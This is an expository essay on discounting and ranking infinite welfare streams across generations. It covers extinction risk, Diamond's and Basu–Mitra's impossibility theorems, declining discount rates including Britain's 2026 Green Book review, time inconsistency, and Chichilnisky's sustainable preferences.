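The risk of extinction is a separate reason to give later welfare less weight. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a constant yearly extinction risk M gives welfare t years ahead a weight of (1 − M)ᵗ. This is the same as discounting at a constant rate of M/(1 − M), which is almost exactly M when M is small.

The weights are the same but the reason for them is different. On this view, people a thousand years from now matter just as much as we do if they exist, and we give their welfare less weight only because they may not exist. Parfit's argument doesn't count against this view, since he thinks we should discount for probability. Nicholas Stern took this approach in his work on climate change. According to Mogensen, Stern reduced δ to a measure of the yearly risk of extinction, while Nordhaus used 1.5%. Stern's value of 0.1% gives welfare 500 years from now about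 a thousand times as much weight as Nordhaus's does.

The difference also matters for policy, because people can change the risk of extinction. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years. Permanently halving the risk would double that, which would be an enormous benefit if later people count equally. A planner who treats the 0.1% as a fixed rate of impatience would miss this benefit, because the weights on future years would stay the same whatever anyone did.

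A constant risk makes the sum finite when welfare has a ceiling, and also for the household with logarithmic utility. But the resulting plan can still be unacceptable. At Stern's rate of 0.1%, people in Dasgupta's simple economy would have to save 98% of their output.

The risk may not be constant, either. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 this year and 1 in (1,000 + t) in year t, so it halves after a thousand years. Humanity then has about a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 9% chance of lasting 10,000. It is certain to die out eventually, but its expected lifespan is infinite. If welfare is the same in every year that people survive, expected total welfare grows without limit as the planning horizon gets longer. Once the horizon is distant, each tenfold extension adds about 2,300 years' worth of welfare.

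If the risk is twice as high at every date, expected total welfare is finite again, at about 999 years' worth. So a finite sum can depend on whether the risk starts at 0.1% or 0.2%, and on how it changes over many thousands of years. Probably no one can estimate the risk that precisely. If the risk instead starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% of its value each year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving forever, so the weights on later welfare never fall below about 0.9.

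## Why equal treatment of generations conflicts with a complete ranking

When extinction is too unlikely to keep expected total welfare finite, an impartial planner has no sum to maximize. But the planner could still use a complete ranking of utility streams to choose between plans. Such a ranking places one of any two streams above the other or treats them as equally good. Kenneth Arrow's "strong argument" for discounting is that no acceptable ranking of this kind treats generations equally.

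*Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) sets out the argument that no complete and transitive ranking of all infinite utility streams can satisfy both the usual continuity condition and the weak Pareto principle unless the planner gives less weight to welfare in the far future. Arrow credited this argument to Koopmans, although Koopmans's 1960 paper was mainly about an individual consumer. Arrow's weak argument was that impartiality asks too much of people. This strong argument is more serious because it implies that impartiality is inconsistent with other conditions that seem hard to give up.

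### Diamond's theorem

When each generation's welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, no complete and transitive ranking of infinite welfare streams can satisfy impartiality, the Pareto principle and continuity together. This is Diamond's best-known result, which he credited to Menahem Yaari. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) examined how much impatience different sets of axioms imply, and the result appears in a survey by Lauwers (2014), *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*. Continuity means that if streams no better than y come arbitrarily close to x, then x is no better than y either. The distance between two streams is the largest gap between them in any one period.

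We can see why the three conditions conflict by comparing two streams that differ only in the first generation's welfare, which is 1 in stream x and 0 in stream y. In both streams, later generations get "ladders" of welfare levels with ever smaller steps: 1/2, then 2/3 and 1/3, then 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and so on forever.

1. By the Pareto principle, x is better than y.
2. Take the first generation in y and the three generations on the ladder with steps of 1/4. Rearrange their welfare levels as in the table below. By impartiality, the new stream is exactly as good as y.
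3. These four generations now each have 1/4 less than in x, and everyone else has the same as in x. So the new stream is at a distance of 1/4 from x.
4. The same rearrangement on the ladder with steps of 1/100 gives a stream that is exactly as good as y and only 1/100 away from x. Later ladders bring the distance as close to zero as we like. By continuity, x is no better than y, which contradicts step 1.

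| | First generation | Ladder, first place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream x | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Stream y | 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Stream y, rearranged | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The proof turns a loss of 1 for one generation into a loss of 1/100 for each of a hundred generations. Someone who adds up welfare would say these losses are equally bad. But this kind of continuity depends only on the largest loss in any one period, not on how many generations suffer it, so it counts the second loss as almost nothing. People who care equally about every generation therefore have a good reason to reject it. If we measured distance by adding up the gaps instead, every rearranged stream would stay at a distance of 1 from x, and the proof would fail.

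Lauwers similarly objects that people can manipulate the continuity condition by changing the measure of distance. With one standard measure, every ranking is continuous. However, weakening the Pareto principle doesn't remove the conflict. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel showed that it remains even if a stream must rank higher only when every generation gains, as long as it never ranks lower when no generation loses.

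### Why no score can do the job

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no utility function that assigns each stream a real number can satisfy both impartiality and the Pareto principle, even if we give up continuity. The conflict arises even when each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1.

The proof shows that the number line doesn't have enough room for all the scores. We assign each generation a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction. This is possible because we can put the fractions in a list that begins 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4. For any number r between 0 and 1, which need not be a fraction, the r-stream gives welfare of 1 to every generation whose fraction is below r and 0 to everyone else.

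If we raise one of the zeros in the r-stream to 1, the Pareto principle requires a higher score, so there is a gap between the scores of the original and improved r-streams. Next, pick a number s larger than r. The s-stream gives 1 to every generation that gets it in the r-stream, and also to infinitely many others, whose fractions lie between r and s. By impartiality, it makes no difference which generation gets the extra 1 in the improved r-stream, so we can suppose it is one of these others. The s-stream is then better than the improved r-stream, because it gives 1 to every generation that the improved r-stream does, and to infinitely many more.

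The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r, so no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so there are at least as many fractions as numbers between 0 and 1. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

Koopmans wrote in 1960 that for a planner who is neutral about timing, "there is not enough room in the set of real numbers" to label every level of satisfaction (quoted in Cai and Nitta). Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, extend the result to the overtaking criterion. Although this criterion leaves some pairs unranked, no numerical score can preserve the rankings it does make.

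A utility function that assigns a real number to every possible stream can't be both impartial and sensitive to every generation. It might be both if it only had to score the streams that people could actually bring about. For example, Ramsey's distance from bliss is impartial and gives a finite score to any plan that approaches bliss quickly enough.

### A ranking that nobody can write down

A ranking doesn't have to come from a score. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete and transitive ranking can satisfy both impartiality and the Pareto principle. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) sketches the argument. It starts with the comparisons that the two conditions settle, where one stream is better than another after we rearrange finitely many generations. These leave many pairs open, such as (3, 0, 0, …) and (1, 1, 0, …). A general theorem then guarantees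 that all the missing comparisons can be filled in without contradiction.

Svensson's proof that a complete ranking exists relies on the axiom of choice, which lets us pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if we have no rule for picking. So the proof doesn't specify how the ranking orders (3, 0, 0, …) and (1, 1, 0, …).

Zame and Lauwers independently showed that no other proof could avoid this problem. Zame considers streams with welfare levels between 0 and 1, and requires only impartiality and the weak Pareto principle. The axioms that suffice for almost all of formal economics, which include a much weaker version of the axiom of choice, are not enough to prove that a complete ranking of this kind exists, and no explicit description can be proved to define one. Lauwers's theorem covers streams made up only of zeros and ones. Its only Pareto requirement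 is that a stream ranks higher if infinitely many generations gain and none loses. Any impartial ranking that meets this requirement is either incomplete or impossible to construct.

*Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) slightly changes Svensson's argument to prove that some complete, impartial and Paretian ranking places one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. This disproves Zame's further claim that an impartial ranking must leave almost all pairs tied or unranked. Zame's other theorems still hold, so we would have no way to find out what such a complete ranking recommends.

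Lauwers concludes that Svensson's proof contributes almost nothing to the debate about how to rank streams, which seems right for practical purposes. But the proof does show that impartiality, the Pareto principle and completeness are consistent with one another, so the strong argument is overstated if it is meant to show that impartiality is self-contradictory. However, no explicit rule can satisfy all three conditions.

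### What the overtaking criterion leaves unranked

Giving up completeness makes explicit rules possible. The best known is the overtaking criterion, which ranks one utility stream above another if its running total is higher from some date onward. It is impartial because swapping two generations' utilities doesn't change the running total once both generations have been counted.

Consider this pair, which is ten times a pair that Lauwers uses:

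A = (2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
B = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

The odd-numbered generations do better in A and the even-numbered ones do better in B, so the Pareto principle alone can't rank them. But A's running total leads by 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on forever, so A is better by the overtaking criterion. Now consider a different pair:

C = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …)
D = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …)

C is ahead by 1 after the first period, behind by 1 after the second, ahead by 1 after the third, and so on. Neither stream stays ahead, so the overtaking criterion doesn't rank them.

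The criterion is closely related to horizon-independence. A is better than B because every planner who adds up welfare prefers A, whatever their planning horizon. Planners whose horizon is an odd number of periods prefer C to D, and those whose horizon is an even number prefer D, however far ahead they look. Leaving C and D unranked seems more reasonable than ranking them by an arbitrary end date.

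*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) gets more detailed answers by adding up streams using the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinite numbers. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) gets the infinite value ω, (2, 2, 2, …) gets 2ω, and (0, 1, 1, …) gets ω − 1. These values are impartial and satisfy the Pareto principle, which is possible because they aren't real numbers.

But some values depend on how we set up the hyperreals. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is about ω/2 on some versions and −ω/2 on others. If we accept only the comparisons that hold on every version, we get exactly the same ranking as the overtaking criterion. If we use a single version, the ranking is complete, but choosing one requires the axiom of choice. Ord recognizes that this makes the ranking arbitrary and impossible to specify fully. Still, unlike simple overtaking, the hyperreals also measure how much better one stream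 is than another, which helps when the outcomes are uncertain.

We could also fill some gaps in the ranking by strengthening impartiality. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) look equally good, but no finite number of swaps turns one into the other. Lauwers discusses a stronger condition that also allows infinitely many rearrangements within blocks of a fixed length. Under this condition the two streams are equally good, because swapping the generations within each pair turns one into the other.

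This stronger condition is compatible with the Pareto principle, but not if we also want stationarity. By the condition, (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) are both as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), and so as good as each other. Both begin with 0, so stationarity requires that they remain equally good when we remove it, leaving (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). But the second of these is as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), which is worse than the first by the Pareto principle, so the two are not equally good.

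Allowing every possible rearrangement of generations would be even worse. A future in which 99 of every 100 generations flourish would be no better than one in which 1 in 100 does, because both contain infinitely many generations that flourish and infinitely many that do not.

### Replies that keep the endless future

Accepting an incomplete ranking is a good reply to the theorems, but it doesn't prevent endless postponement. In the eye-operations case, the overtaking criterion always ranks the later of two spending dates higher and ranks never spending last. So no date is best, even though the criterion ranks every pair of options.

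In other economies the overtaking criterion does identify a best plan. Cai and Nitta prove that, under two conditions, a version of this criterion ranks the limit of the best finite plans at least as high as every other available plan. But because the ranking can be incomplete, a planner may not have a plan that is at least as good as all the others. History of Economic Thought Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* points out that a plan may count as "optimal" because no other plan is better, even if it is not better than every other plan. A planner with several such plans would need another reason to choose between them.

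Giving up continuity also does not solve the postponement problem. Diamond's kind of continuity would not determine when the community should stop waiting, because spending the fund in a thousand years is still far from never spending it when distance is measured by the largest gap between the two streams. The other kind of continuity, under which plans that agree for long enough get nearly the same score, does guarantee a best date. Impartiality and the Pareto principle rule out this kind too, because treating one more patient in year 1,000 must be just as much of an improvement as treating one more today.

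Another reply is to weaken the Pareto principle. Dubey and Laguzzi require a stream to be better when no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. An impartial score can satisfy this, but only if the possible welfare levels don't include a chain that is endless both upwards and downwards, as the positive and negative whole numbers are. Any continuous range of levels includes such a chain, so no such score exists if welfare varies continuously.

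If the possible levels are 0, 1, 2 and so on, streams are ranked first by how many generations are at 0, with fewer being better. Ties are broken by the number of generations at 1, then at 2, and so on, stopping at the first level that infinitely many generations share. If the community has to spend its whole fund in one year, every plan leaves infinitely many years without operations, at level 0, so all the plans tie, including never treating anyone.

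The same score does prevent postponement if the community can spread the operations out. It can pay for five operations every year by spending only the interest, or it can reinvest the interest for 15 years and then pay for ten every year forever. Five a year from the start scores higher, because the other plan has 15 years with no operations. The score has a serious drawback, though, since no permanent gain, however large, could justify a single extra year without operations.

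Ranking streams by their long-run average has the opposite effect. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2025) derives this ranking from simple axioms for streams that have a long-run average, and extends the analysis to all streams with bounded welfare. The average is impartial and explicit, but it is unaffected by what happens to any finite number of generations. Fifteen years without operations would not lower it, and neither would another fifteen. So the community could always raise the average by waiting longer, and would never have a reason to stop waiting.

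### Hammond and Stern's reply

Chichilnisky and colleagues, who include Peter Hammond and Nicholas Stern, instead reject the assumption that humanity will last forever. They begin with a finite population and ask what an impartial benefactor would choose without knowing which person they will turn out to be. William Vickrey and John Harsanyi developed this idea before John Rawls called it the "original position". The derivation goes roughly as follows:

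1. The benefactor has some probability of becoming each person. A rational benefactor chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.
2. Suppose that two policies differ only in what they do to two people. By a principle of Patrick Suppes's, swapping those two people's prospects under both policies should not change which policy is better.
3. This requires the benefactor to have the same probability of becoming either person. With n people, the probability of becoming each one is therefore 1/n.
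4. So the benefactor should maximize average utility, which, for a fixed population, is the same as maximizing total utility.

Someone could reject the first step. Rawls, for example, thought that people in this position should be far more cautious than expected utility allows. But if we accept that step, we get an impartial sum without discounting.

The method fails with infinitely many people, because they can't all have the same probability of being selected. If each person's probability is zero, the total is zero, and if it is any positive number, the total is more than 1. Chichilnisky and colleagues therefore include the risk of extinction. They give each person the same chance of selection on the condition that humanity survives long enough for that person's generation to exist.

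Suppose that every generation is the same size and has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The expected number of generations is then ten. The benefactor has a 10% chance of belonging to the first generation, 9% for the second, 8.1% for the third, and so on, and these chances add up to 100%. Maximizing expected utility means maximizing the sum of everyone's welfare, weighted by the probability that their generation will exist.

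This avoids the theorems by changing what impartiality means. Swapping the welfare that a plan provides for the first and hundredth generations changes the plan's score, because the hundredth generation may never exist. Sidgwick's exception for uncertainty seems to allow this.

The method also requires that individual utility have an upper and a lower limit, and that the expected number of people who will ever live be finite. The second condition fails in Koopmans's economy if the population grows by 3% a year and the risk of extinction is 0.1%.

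When both conditions hold, everything after a sufficiently late date makes almost no difference to the score, so some date must be best and endless postponement is impossible. But the community with the eye operations can no longer assume that there will always be more patients. Suppose it must spend the whole fund in a single year, the population stays at 8 billion, and everyone needs one operation. With a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, it should wait about 373 years, until it can treat everybody. This date does not depend on an arbitrary horizon.

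Ord objects that infinities return unless we are certain the future is finite. Even if we are sure the yearly risk of extinction is constant, we may not know how low it is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2%. Risks between 0.02% and 0.2% contribute about 1,150 years to humanity's expected lifespan. Risks between 0.002% and 0.02% contribute another 1,150 years, and so does each tenfold lower range, so the expected lifespan is infinite.

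Chichilnisky and colleagues could reply that the risk can't be arbitrarily low, because the sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable and there will always be some danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes. In this example, lowering the minimum annual risk a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a trillion, raises the expected lifespan only from about 7,300 years to about 10,700.

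## Discount rates that fall with distance in time

A constant discount rate high enough to limit saving today gives the distant future almost no weight. One compromise is to use an ordinary rate for the near future and a lower one after that. If the rate is 4% for 50 years and then 1%, welfare 500 years from now counts for about half a million times as much as it would at a constant 4%. It still has only 0.0016 of the weight of present welfare, and the change after 50 years looks arbitrary. A planner who is unsure which constant rate is right can also arrive at falling rates without choosing them directly.

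### Averaging over uncertain rates

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that when the discount rate is uncertain, the effective rate for the very distant future approaches the lowest of the possible rates. Heal and Millner (2013) summarize this result in *Discounting under Disagreement*.

Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A planner multiplies future benefits by a discount factor, so the expected value of a benefit depends on the average of the two possible factors, not on the average rate of 4%.

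| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Constant rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | 0.00002 | 1.1% |

With continuous instead of yearly compounding, the ten-year rate is 3.6%. After a century the 7% case contributes almost nothing, so the average is about half the factor at 1%. That halving changes the yearly rate less as the period gets longer, so the rate approaches 1%. This has a large effect on decisions, since a benefit of £1 million in 200 years is worth about £390 today at 4%, but about £68,000 with the averaged factors.

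The same uncertainty can seem to support the opposite conclusion. £1 invested for a century grows to £2.70 at 1% or £868 at 7%. The average is about £435, which implies a rate of 6.3%, and over longer periods the implied rate rises towards 7%. Weitzman's analysis needs a formal basis in welfare economics to resolve this conflict, and Jaakkola and Millner (2022) complain in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* that it lacks one.

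Welfare economics supports Weitzman's average in one simple case, where there is no pure time preference, utility is logarithmic, and consumption grows at the same uncertain rate as investments. At 7%, the £1 becomes £868, but people are also 868 times richer, so the £868 adds no more to their welfare than £1 adds today. A benefit of a fixed size, by contrast, does much more good if growth has been slow, and averaging the discount factors takes this into account.

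Weitzman was discounting goods. Someone who is unsure which rate of pure time preference is morally right could average the weights on welfare in the same way, but would first have to decide how to compare the views. The table gives both rates the same weight today. If each rate instead gets the same total weight to spread over all future years, the implied rate over a century rises from 1.7% to 3.0%. It's hard to see how to determine which comparison is correct.

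### When people disagree about the rate

Heal and Millner get a similar result without assuming any uncertainty. They treat discount rates as value judgments, no more correct or incorrect than a preference for whisky over wine. In their model, members of a group discount welfare at different constant rates and share a productive resource, such as a fishery or a stock of capital. A planner gives each member's welfare a fixed weight and decides how much everyone consumes at each date.

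Suppose a group has two members with logarithmic utility and equal weights, and their discount rates are 1% and 7%. They consume the same amount in the first year. Because the impatient member values later consumption less, the efficient allocation gives the patient member a growing share, which reaches 64% in year 10 and 99.7% in year 100. In this case the group's discount rate is the average of its members' rates, weighted by their consumption. It starts at 4%, falls to about 3.2% by year 10, and is barely above 1% by year 100.

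Heal and Millner prove that if a single person's best plan would match the group's, that person's discount rate must approach the lowest rate in the group. If all members share a utility function with constant σ and their rates follow a gamma distribution (a common bell-like curve with a long upper tail), the group's rate falls along a hyperbola.

Weitzman used this distribution in 2001, after surveying economists about the right rate for long-term projects. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) reports that the answers averaged 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94%. With these figures, the rate falls from 3.96% now to about 2.4% in 30 years, 1.2% in 100 and 0.5% in 300.

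The long-run rate falls because impatient people trade later consumption for earlier consumption. This doesn't show that the most patient person is right. The trade seems fair if the impatient people themselves consume less later, but less fair if their descendants do.

### Planners who might change their minds

Millner proposed another approach in 2020, which Jaakkola and Millner apply to climate policy. Each planner has a favourite theory but admits that they may hold a different one later, and gives weight to the values they might come to hold. In the simplest version, the value of a plan to someone who holds theory i is

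Vᵢ = uᵢ + (wᵢ₁V₁ + wᵢ₂V₂ + …) / (1 + δᵢ)

Here uᵢ is this year's utility and δᵢ is the theory's rate of pure time preference. wᵢⱼ is the chance of holding theory j next year, and Vⱼ is how good the rest of the plan will then seem.

If two planners disagree only about the discount rate, with one favouring 1% and the other 7%, and neither can ever change their mind, the patient planner gives welfare a century from now about 320 times as much weight as the impatient one does. Suppose instead that each has a 2.5% chance of switching to the other's rate every year. The patient planner's rate then rises with distance in time and the impatient planner's falls, until both are about 2.6%. The patient planner now gives welfare a century from now only about 2.7 times as much weight as the impatient one does, and this ratio hardly changes for later dates.

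Jaakkola and Millner find a similar effect in a full climate model for the social cost of carbon, which is the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If planners allow for a change of view once every 40 years on average, the range of their estimates shrinks almost fivefold. The planners are also time consistent, even though their values may change, because their plans already cover what to do after each possible change.

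This is a useful way to reduce disagreement, but the patient planner concedes a lot, since the weight they give to welfare in a century falls from 0.37 to 0.09. Even if the patient planner had started with no pure time preference, both planners would end up with a rate of about 1.7%. Someone who agrees with Sidgwick might accept that they could come to favour the present, but see this as a mistake to guard against, like a future addiction.

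### The long-run rate decides how much to save

A falling discount rate gives the distant future more weight, but it can also bring back the problem that discounting was meant to solve. Whether the best plans for distant end dates settle on a positive level of consumption today depends on the rate's long-run value, not its initial value.

Suppose the community with the eye operations averages the weights for 1% and 11%. Its discount rate for the first year is about 5.8%, more than the 5% its fund earns, so it would rather treat 100 patients now than 105 next year. But it values waiting a century as much as treating about 2,400 patients today, and waiting longer is better still. With the averaged weights, every date for spending the money is worse than some later one, whereas at a constant 5.8% the community would spend it immediately.

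The household that lives off its wealth has the same problem if σ is 0.5. At a constant discount rate of 4%, it would consume about 2.9% of its wealth in the first year of an endless plan. If it instead averages the weights from discount rates of 1% and 7%, the first-year share shrinks towards zero as the plan's end date moves further away, because 1% is below the household's threshold of about 2.5%.

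The household does better with logarithmic utility, because it only needs the weights on all future years to have a finite sum. It then consumes about 1.7% of its wealth in the first year. The weights implied by Weitzman's survey also have a finite sum, but they wouldn't if the standard deviation of the economists' answers had been at least as large as the mean. If the household gives even a 10% chance that the right rate is zero, the weight on later welfare never falls below 0.1. The distant future is then not neglected, but the sum is infinite, so the first-year share goes to zero again.

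### The British government's falling rates

Britain introduced falling discount rates in 2003 in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging public projects, and many other governments followed. The Treasury's February 2026 guidance, *Discounting*, set a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years: 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk, and 2% because people are likely to be richer in the future. The Treasury justified lower rates after 30 years by citing uncertainty about these figures.

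Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, recommended lower rates for every period.

| Years ahead | February 2026 guidance | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Value today of £1 million in 125 years | about £27,000 | about £45,000 |

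At a constant 3.5%, £1 million in 125 years would be worth about £14,000 today, so the February schedule roughly doubled its value.

Freeman and Groom call the theory behind falling rates robust, but find that the evidence supports a smaller fall than the old schedule assumed. In British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, the ordinary ups and downs of growth are too small and brief to lower long-term rates much. Only uncertainty about whether the economy will enter a long period of much slower growth lowers them substantially. Many of the people they surveyed expected consumption growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

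This kind of uncertainty affects the discount rate on goods. The rate of pure time preference can stay constant, so a falling official rate doesn't necessarily show that a government cares more about later people's welfare. The February guidance dealt with pure time preference separately. For projects lasting more than 50 years, HM Treasury asked officials to repeat the calculation without it, using rates that started at 3% and fell to 0.86% after 300 years. Freeman and Groom recommended replacing this second calculation with a list of undiscounted benefits and costs over time, so that people can discuss fairness between generations directly.

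For benefits more than 125 years away, they recommended a detailed study of each project's effects on welfare, because a small error in the discount rate compounds into an enormous error in present value. This seems sensible, but whoever carries out the study still has to decide how much weight to give later welfare.

In autumn 2026 the government cut the headline rate to 3%. The old rate of 3.5% had been in place since 2003 (York Health Economics Consortium, *The Social Discount Rate Shift*). The government accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years (University of York, 2026).

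### A sacrifice that is always due later

The main drawback of falling rates is that they can lead later planners to disagree with earlier ones, which was Ramsey's reason for keeping the rate constant. The February 2026 schedule can produce this conflict. Suppose a flood barrier costs £100 million and brings a single benefit of £260 million 30 years after it is built. If the government builds it in 2026, the present value of the benefit is about £93 million, which is less than the cost. If the government plans to build it in 2056, the present value in 2026 is £35.6 million for the cost and £38.2 million for the benefit, which arrives in 2086. So officials in 2026 should decline to build the barrier now but plan to build it in 30 years.

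In 2056, officials who apply the same schedule from their own date will find that the barrier costs £100 million and has a discounted benefit of £93 million. They will postpone it to 2086, and the officials of 2086 will postpone it again. The barrier is never built, because officials at each date conclude that it will be worth building in 30 years but not now. Under Freeman and Groom's rates, the barrier with a benefit of £260 million would be worth building at once, but one with a benefit of £220 million would be postponed repeatedly.

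Saving can fall short of the plan in the same way. The household with logarithmic utility that averages the weights for discount rates of 1% and 7% plans to consume 1.7% of its wealth this year and a gradually declining share after that, reaching 1.0% after a century. If it kept to this plan, its wealth would grow 42-fold in that century. But if it makes a new plan every year by the same method, it consumes 1.7% every year, and its wealth grows only 23-fold.

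### Falling rates that don't cause reversals

These reversals happen because the rate depends on how long after the decision an event occurs. If it depended on the calendar date instead, officials could use 3.5% until 2056 and 3% after that. The officials of 2056 would then compare 2056 with 2086 at 3%, as their predecessors did, and would build the barrier.

It is hard to explain why the year 2056 should matter. Officials in 2056 would use a lower rate for their next 30 years than officials in 2026 used for theirs, even if nothing else had changed. A group whose members disagree about the rate has a similar problem. It can keep to its original plan by keeping its initial weights, but in the two-member example this leaves the impatient member with only 0.3% of consumption after a century. If the planner starts again with equal weights, that member gets half, but the group no longer follows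 its original plan.

Heal and Millner suggest that the group could require unanimous agreement for any change to its plan. The first plan is efficient, so any change would make at least one member worse off, and that member would refuse. This rule works for people who accepted the plan. It is less attractive for a society, because it would bind people born later to an agreement they had no part in, and let any one of them block a change that nearly all the others wanted.

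New information is a better reason to abandon a plan. Suppose officials today think the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and they will find out which by 2056. At 1%, the barrier's benefit will be worth about £193 million in 2056, and at 7% only about £34 million. So their best plan is to build the barrier in 2056 if the rate is 1% and cancel it otherwise. If their successors learn that the rate is 7% and cancel the barrier, they are following that plan.

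Britain's falling rates are meant to reflect this uncertainty, so they need not lead to reversals if officials update them as they learn more about growth. Officials would postpone the barrier forever only if they restarted the same schedule each time, regardless of what they had learned.

### An axiom about delayed projects

Dong-Xuan and Bich start from a condition on projects instead of averaging rates. If adding a project to the status quo is an improvement, then adding the same project one period later must be an improvement too. They prove that, together with some more standard axioms, this leads to a rule they call variational discounting:

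V = the minimum, over all discount factors β from 0 up to but not including 1, of (1 − β)(u₀ + βu₁ + β²u₂ + …) + c(β)

The planner values a stream under each discount factor β and adds a penalty, c(β), which is larger for factors the planner trusts less. The stream's score is the lowest of these sums. A factor the planner fully trusts has no penalty, and one with an infinite penalty cannot affect the score. If the planner always follows the experts when they agree, only the factors that some expert recommends can affect it.

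The rule is cautious. Suppose the planner fully trusts discount rates of 1% and 7% and rules out all others, and welfare is currently the same every year. A project then has to pass at both rates. The planner rejects a project that lowers welfare by 20 units now and raises it by 1 unit every year after that, because it passes at 1% but fails at 7%. The planner also rejects the reverse project, which raises welfare by 20 units now and lowers it by 1 unit every later year, because it fails at 1%. The rule therefore protects later people from new harms, but it also prevents the living from making many worthwhile investments for them.

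The axiom doesn't stop planners from putting projects off, either. It requires that a project worth starting now is also worth starting later, but the flood barrier is worth starting later and not now. Dong-Xuan and Bich acknowledge that their rule is time inconsistent. For example, suppose the planner trusts 7% a little less and gives it a penalty of 0.36. For the project that costs 20 units, starting now scores about −0.01, doing nothing scores 0, and starting next year scores about +0.01. The planner will therefore put the project off until next year, and will do the same every year.

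The axiom is also open to question. Suppose the first generation has no welfare and every later one has 10 units. A project that gives the first generation 5 units and takes 4 from the second looks like an improvement. If the project starts one generation later, it gives 5 units to the second generation and takes 4 from the third, though the two were equally well off. Someone who cares about equality could reasonably support the original project and oppose the delayed one.

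## Ruling out dictatorship by the present and by the future

A planner can also give the very distant future a separate weight that doesn't shrink however steeply the planner discounts everything else. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (1996) derived a rule of this kind from two axioms. One axiom prevents the present alone from determining every comparison between utility streams, and the other prevents the distant future alone from doing so.

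### Two kinds of dictatorship

Chichilnisky assumes that welfare has an upper and a lower limit. In her definitions, she splits each stream after some generation K into an opening stretch and a tail.

- **Dictatorship of the present:** whenever stream x is better than stream y, there is some date such that, for every K after it, x stays better whatever we put in place of the two tails.
- **Dictatorship of the future:** whenever x is better than y, there is some date such that, for every K after it, x stays better whatever we put in place of the two opening stretches.

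The axioms forbid dictatorship by the present and by the future. Chichilnisky calls a ranking a "sustainable preference" if it satisfies these axioms, gives every stream a numerical score, and gives a higher score whenever any generation gains.

Discounted sums make the present a dictator. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 10 and the discount rate is 1%. Streams x and y are the same except in the first year, when x gives 6 units and y gives 5. Welfare from year 696 on can change a discounted sum by slightly less than one unit in total, so x stays better even if everyone from that year on has 0 in x and 10 in y. A lower rate only moves the date further off, and the same happens with any weights that have a finite sum. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which looks for ways to combine the preferences of successive decision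 makers, calls a similar result a "finite prefix dictatorship" and considers it not much better than letting the first period decide everything.

Ranking utility streams by their long-run average makes the future a dictator. If stream x averages 6 and stream y averages 5, x ranks higher even if each of its first billion generations has utility 0 and each of the first billion in y has 10. Some streams also have no long-run average, such as one that alternates between good and bad eras, each ten times as long as the last.

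### A discounted sum plus a term for the tail

It may seem that no ranking could satisfy both axioms, but Chichilnisky proved that adding the two kinds of dictator together produces a rule that is neither. She also proved that every sustainable preference has this form if it is continuous and "independent", which means that the rate at which it trades one generation's welfare for another's doesn't depend on how well off they are:

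W = λ₀u₀ + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + φ(u)

The weights λ are all positive and have a finite sum. The tail term φ(u) depends only on the tail of the stream, so changing the welfare of finitely many generations never affects it. Without independence, other rules can satisfy the axioms, including those in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*.

Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, use a version that is easier to calculate. For streams that settle down, it is

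V = (1 − α) × D + α × L

Here L is the level that welfare approaches in the long run, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the tail. D is the discounted average, the discounted sum divided by the sum of the discount weights, so a stream of 5 units every year has a D of 5.

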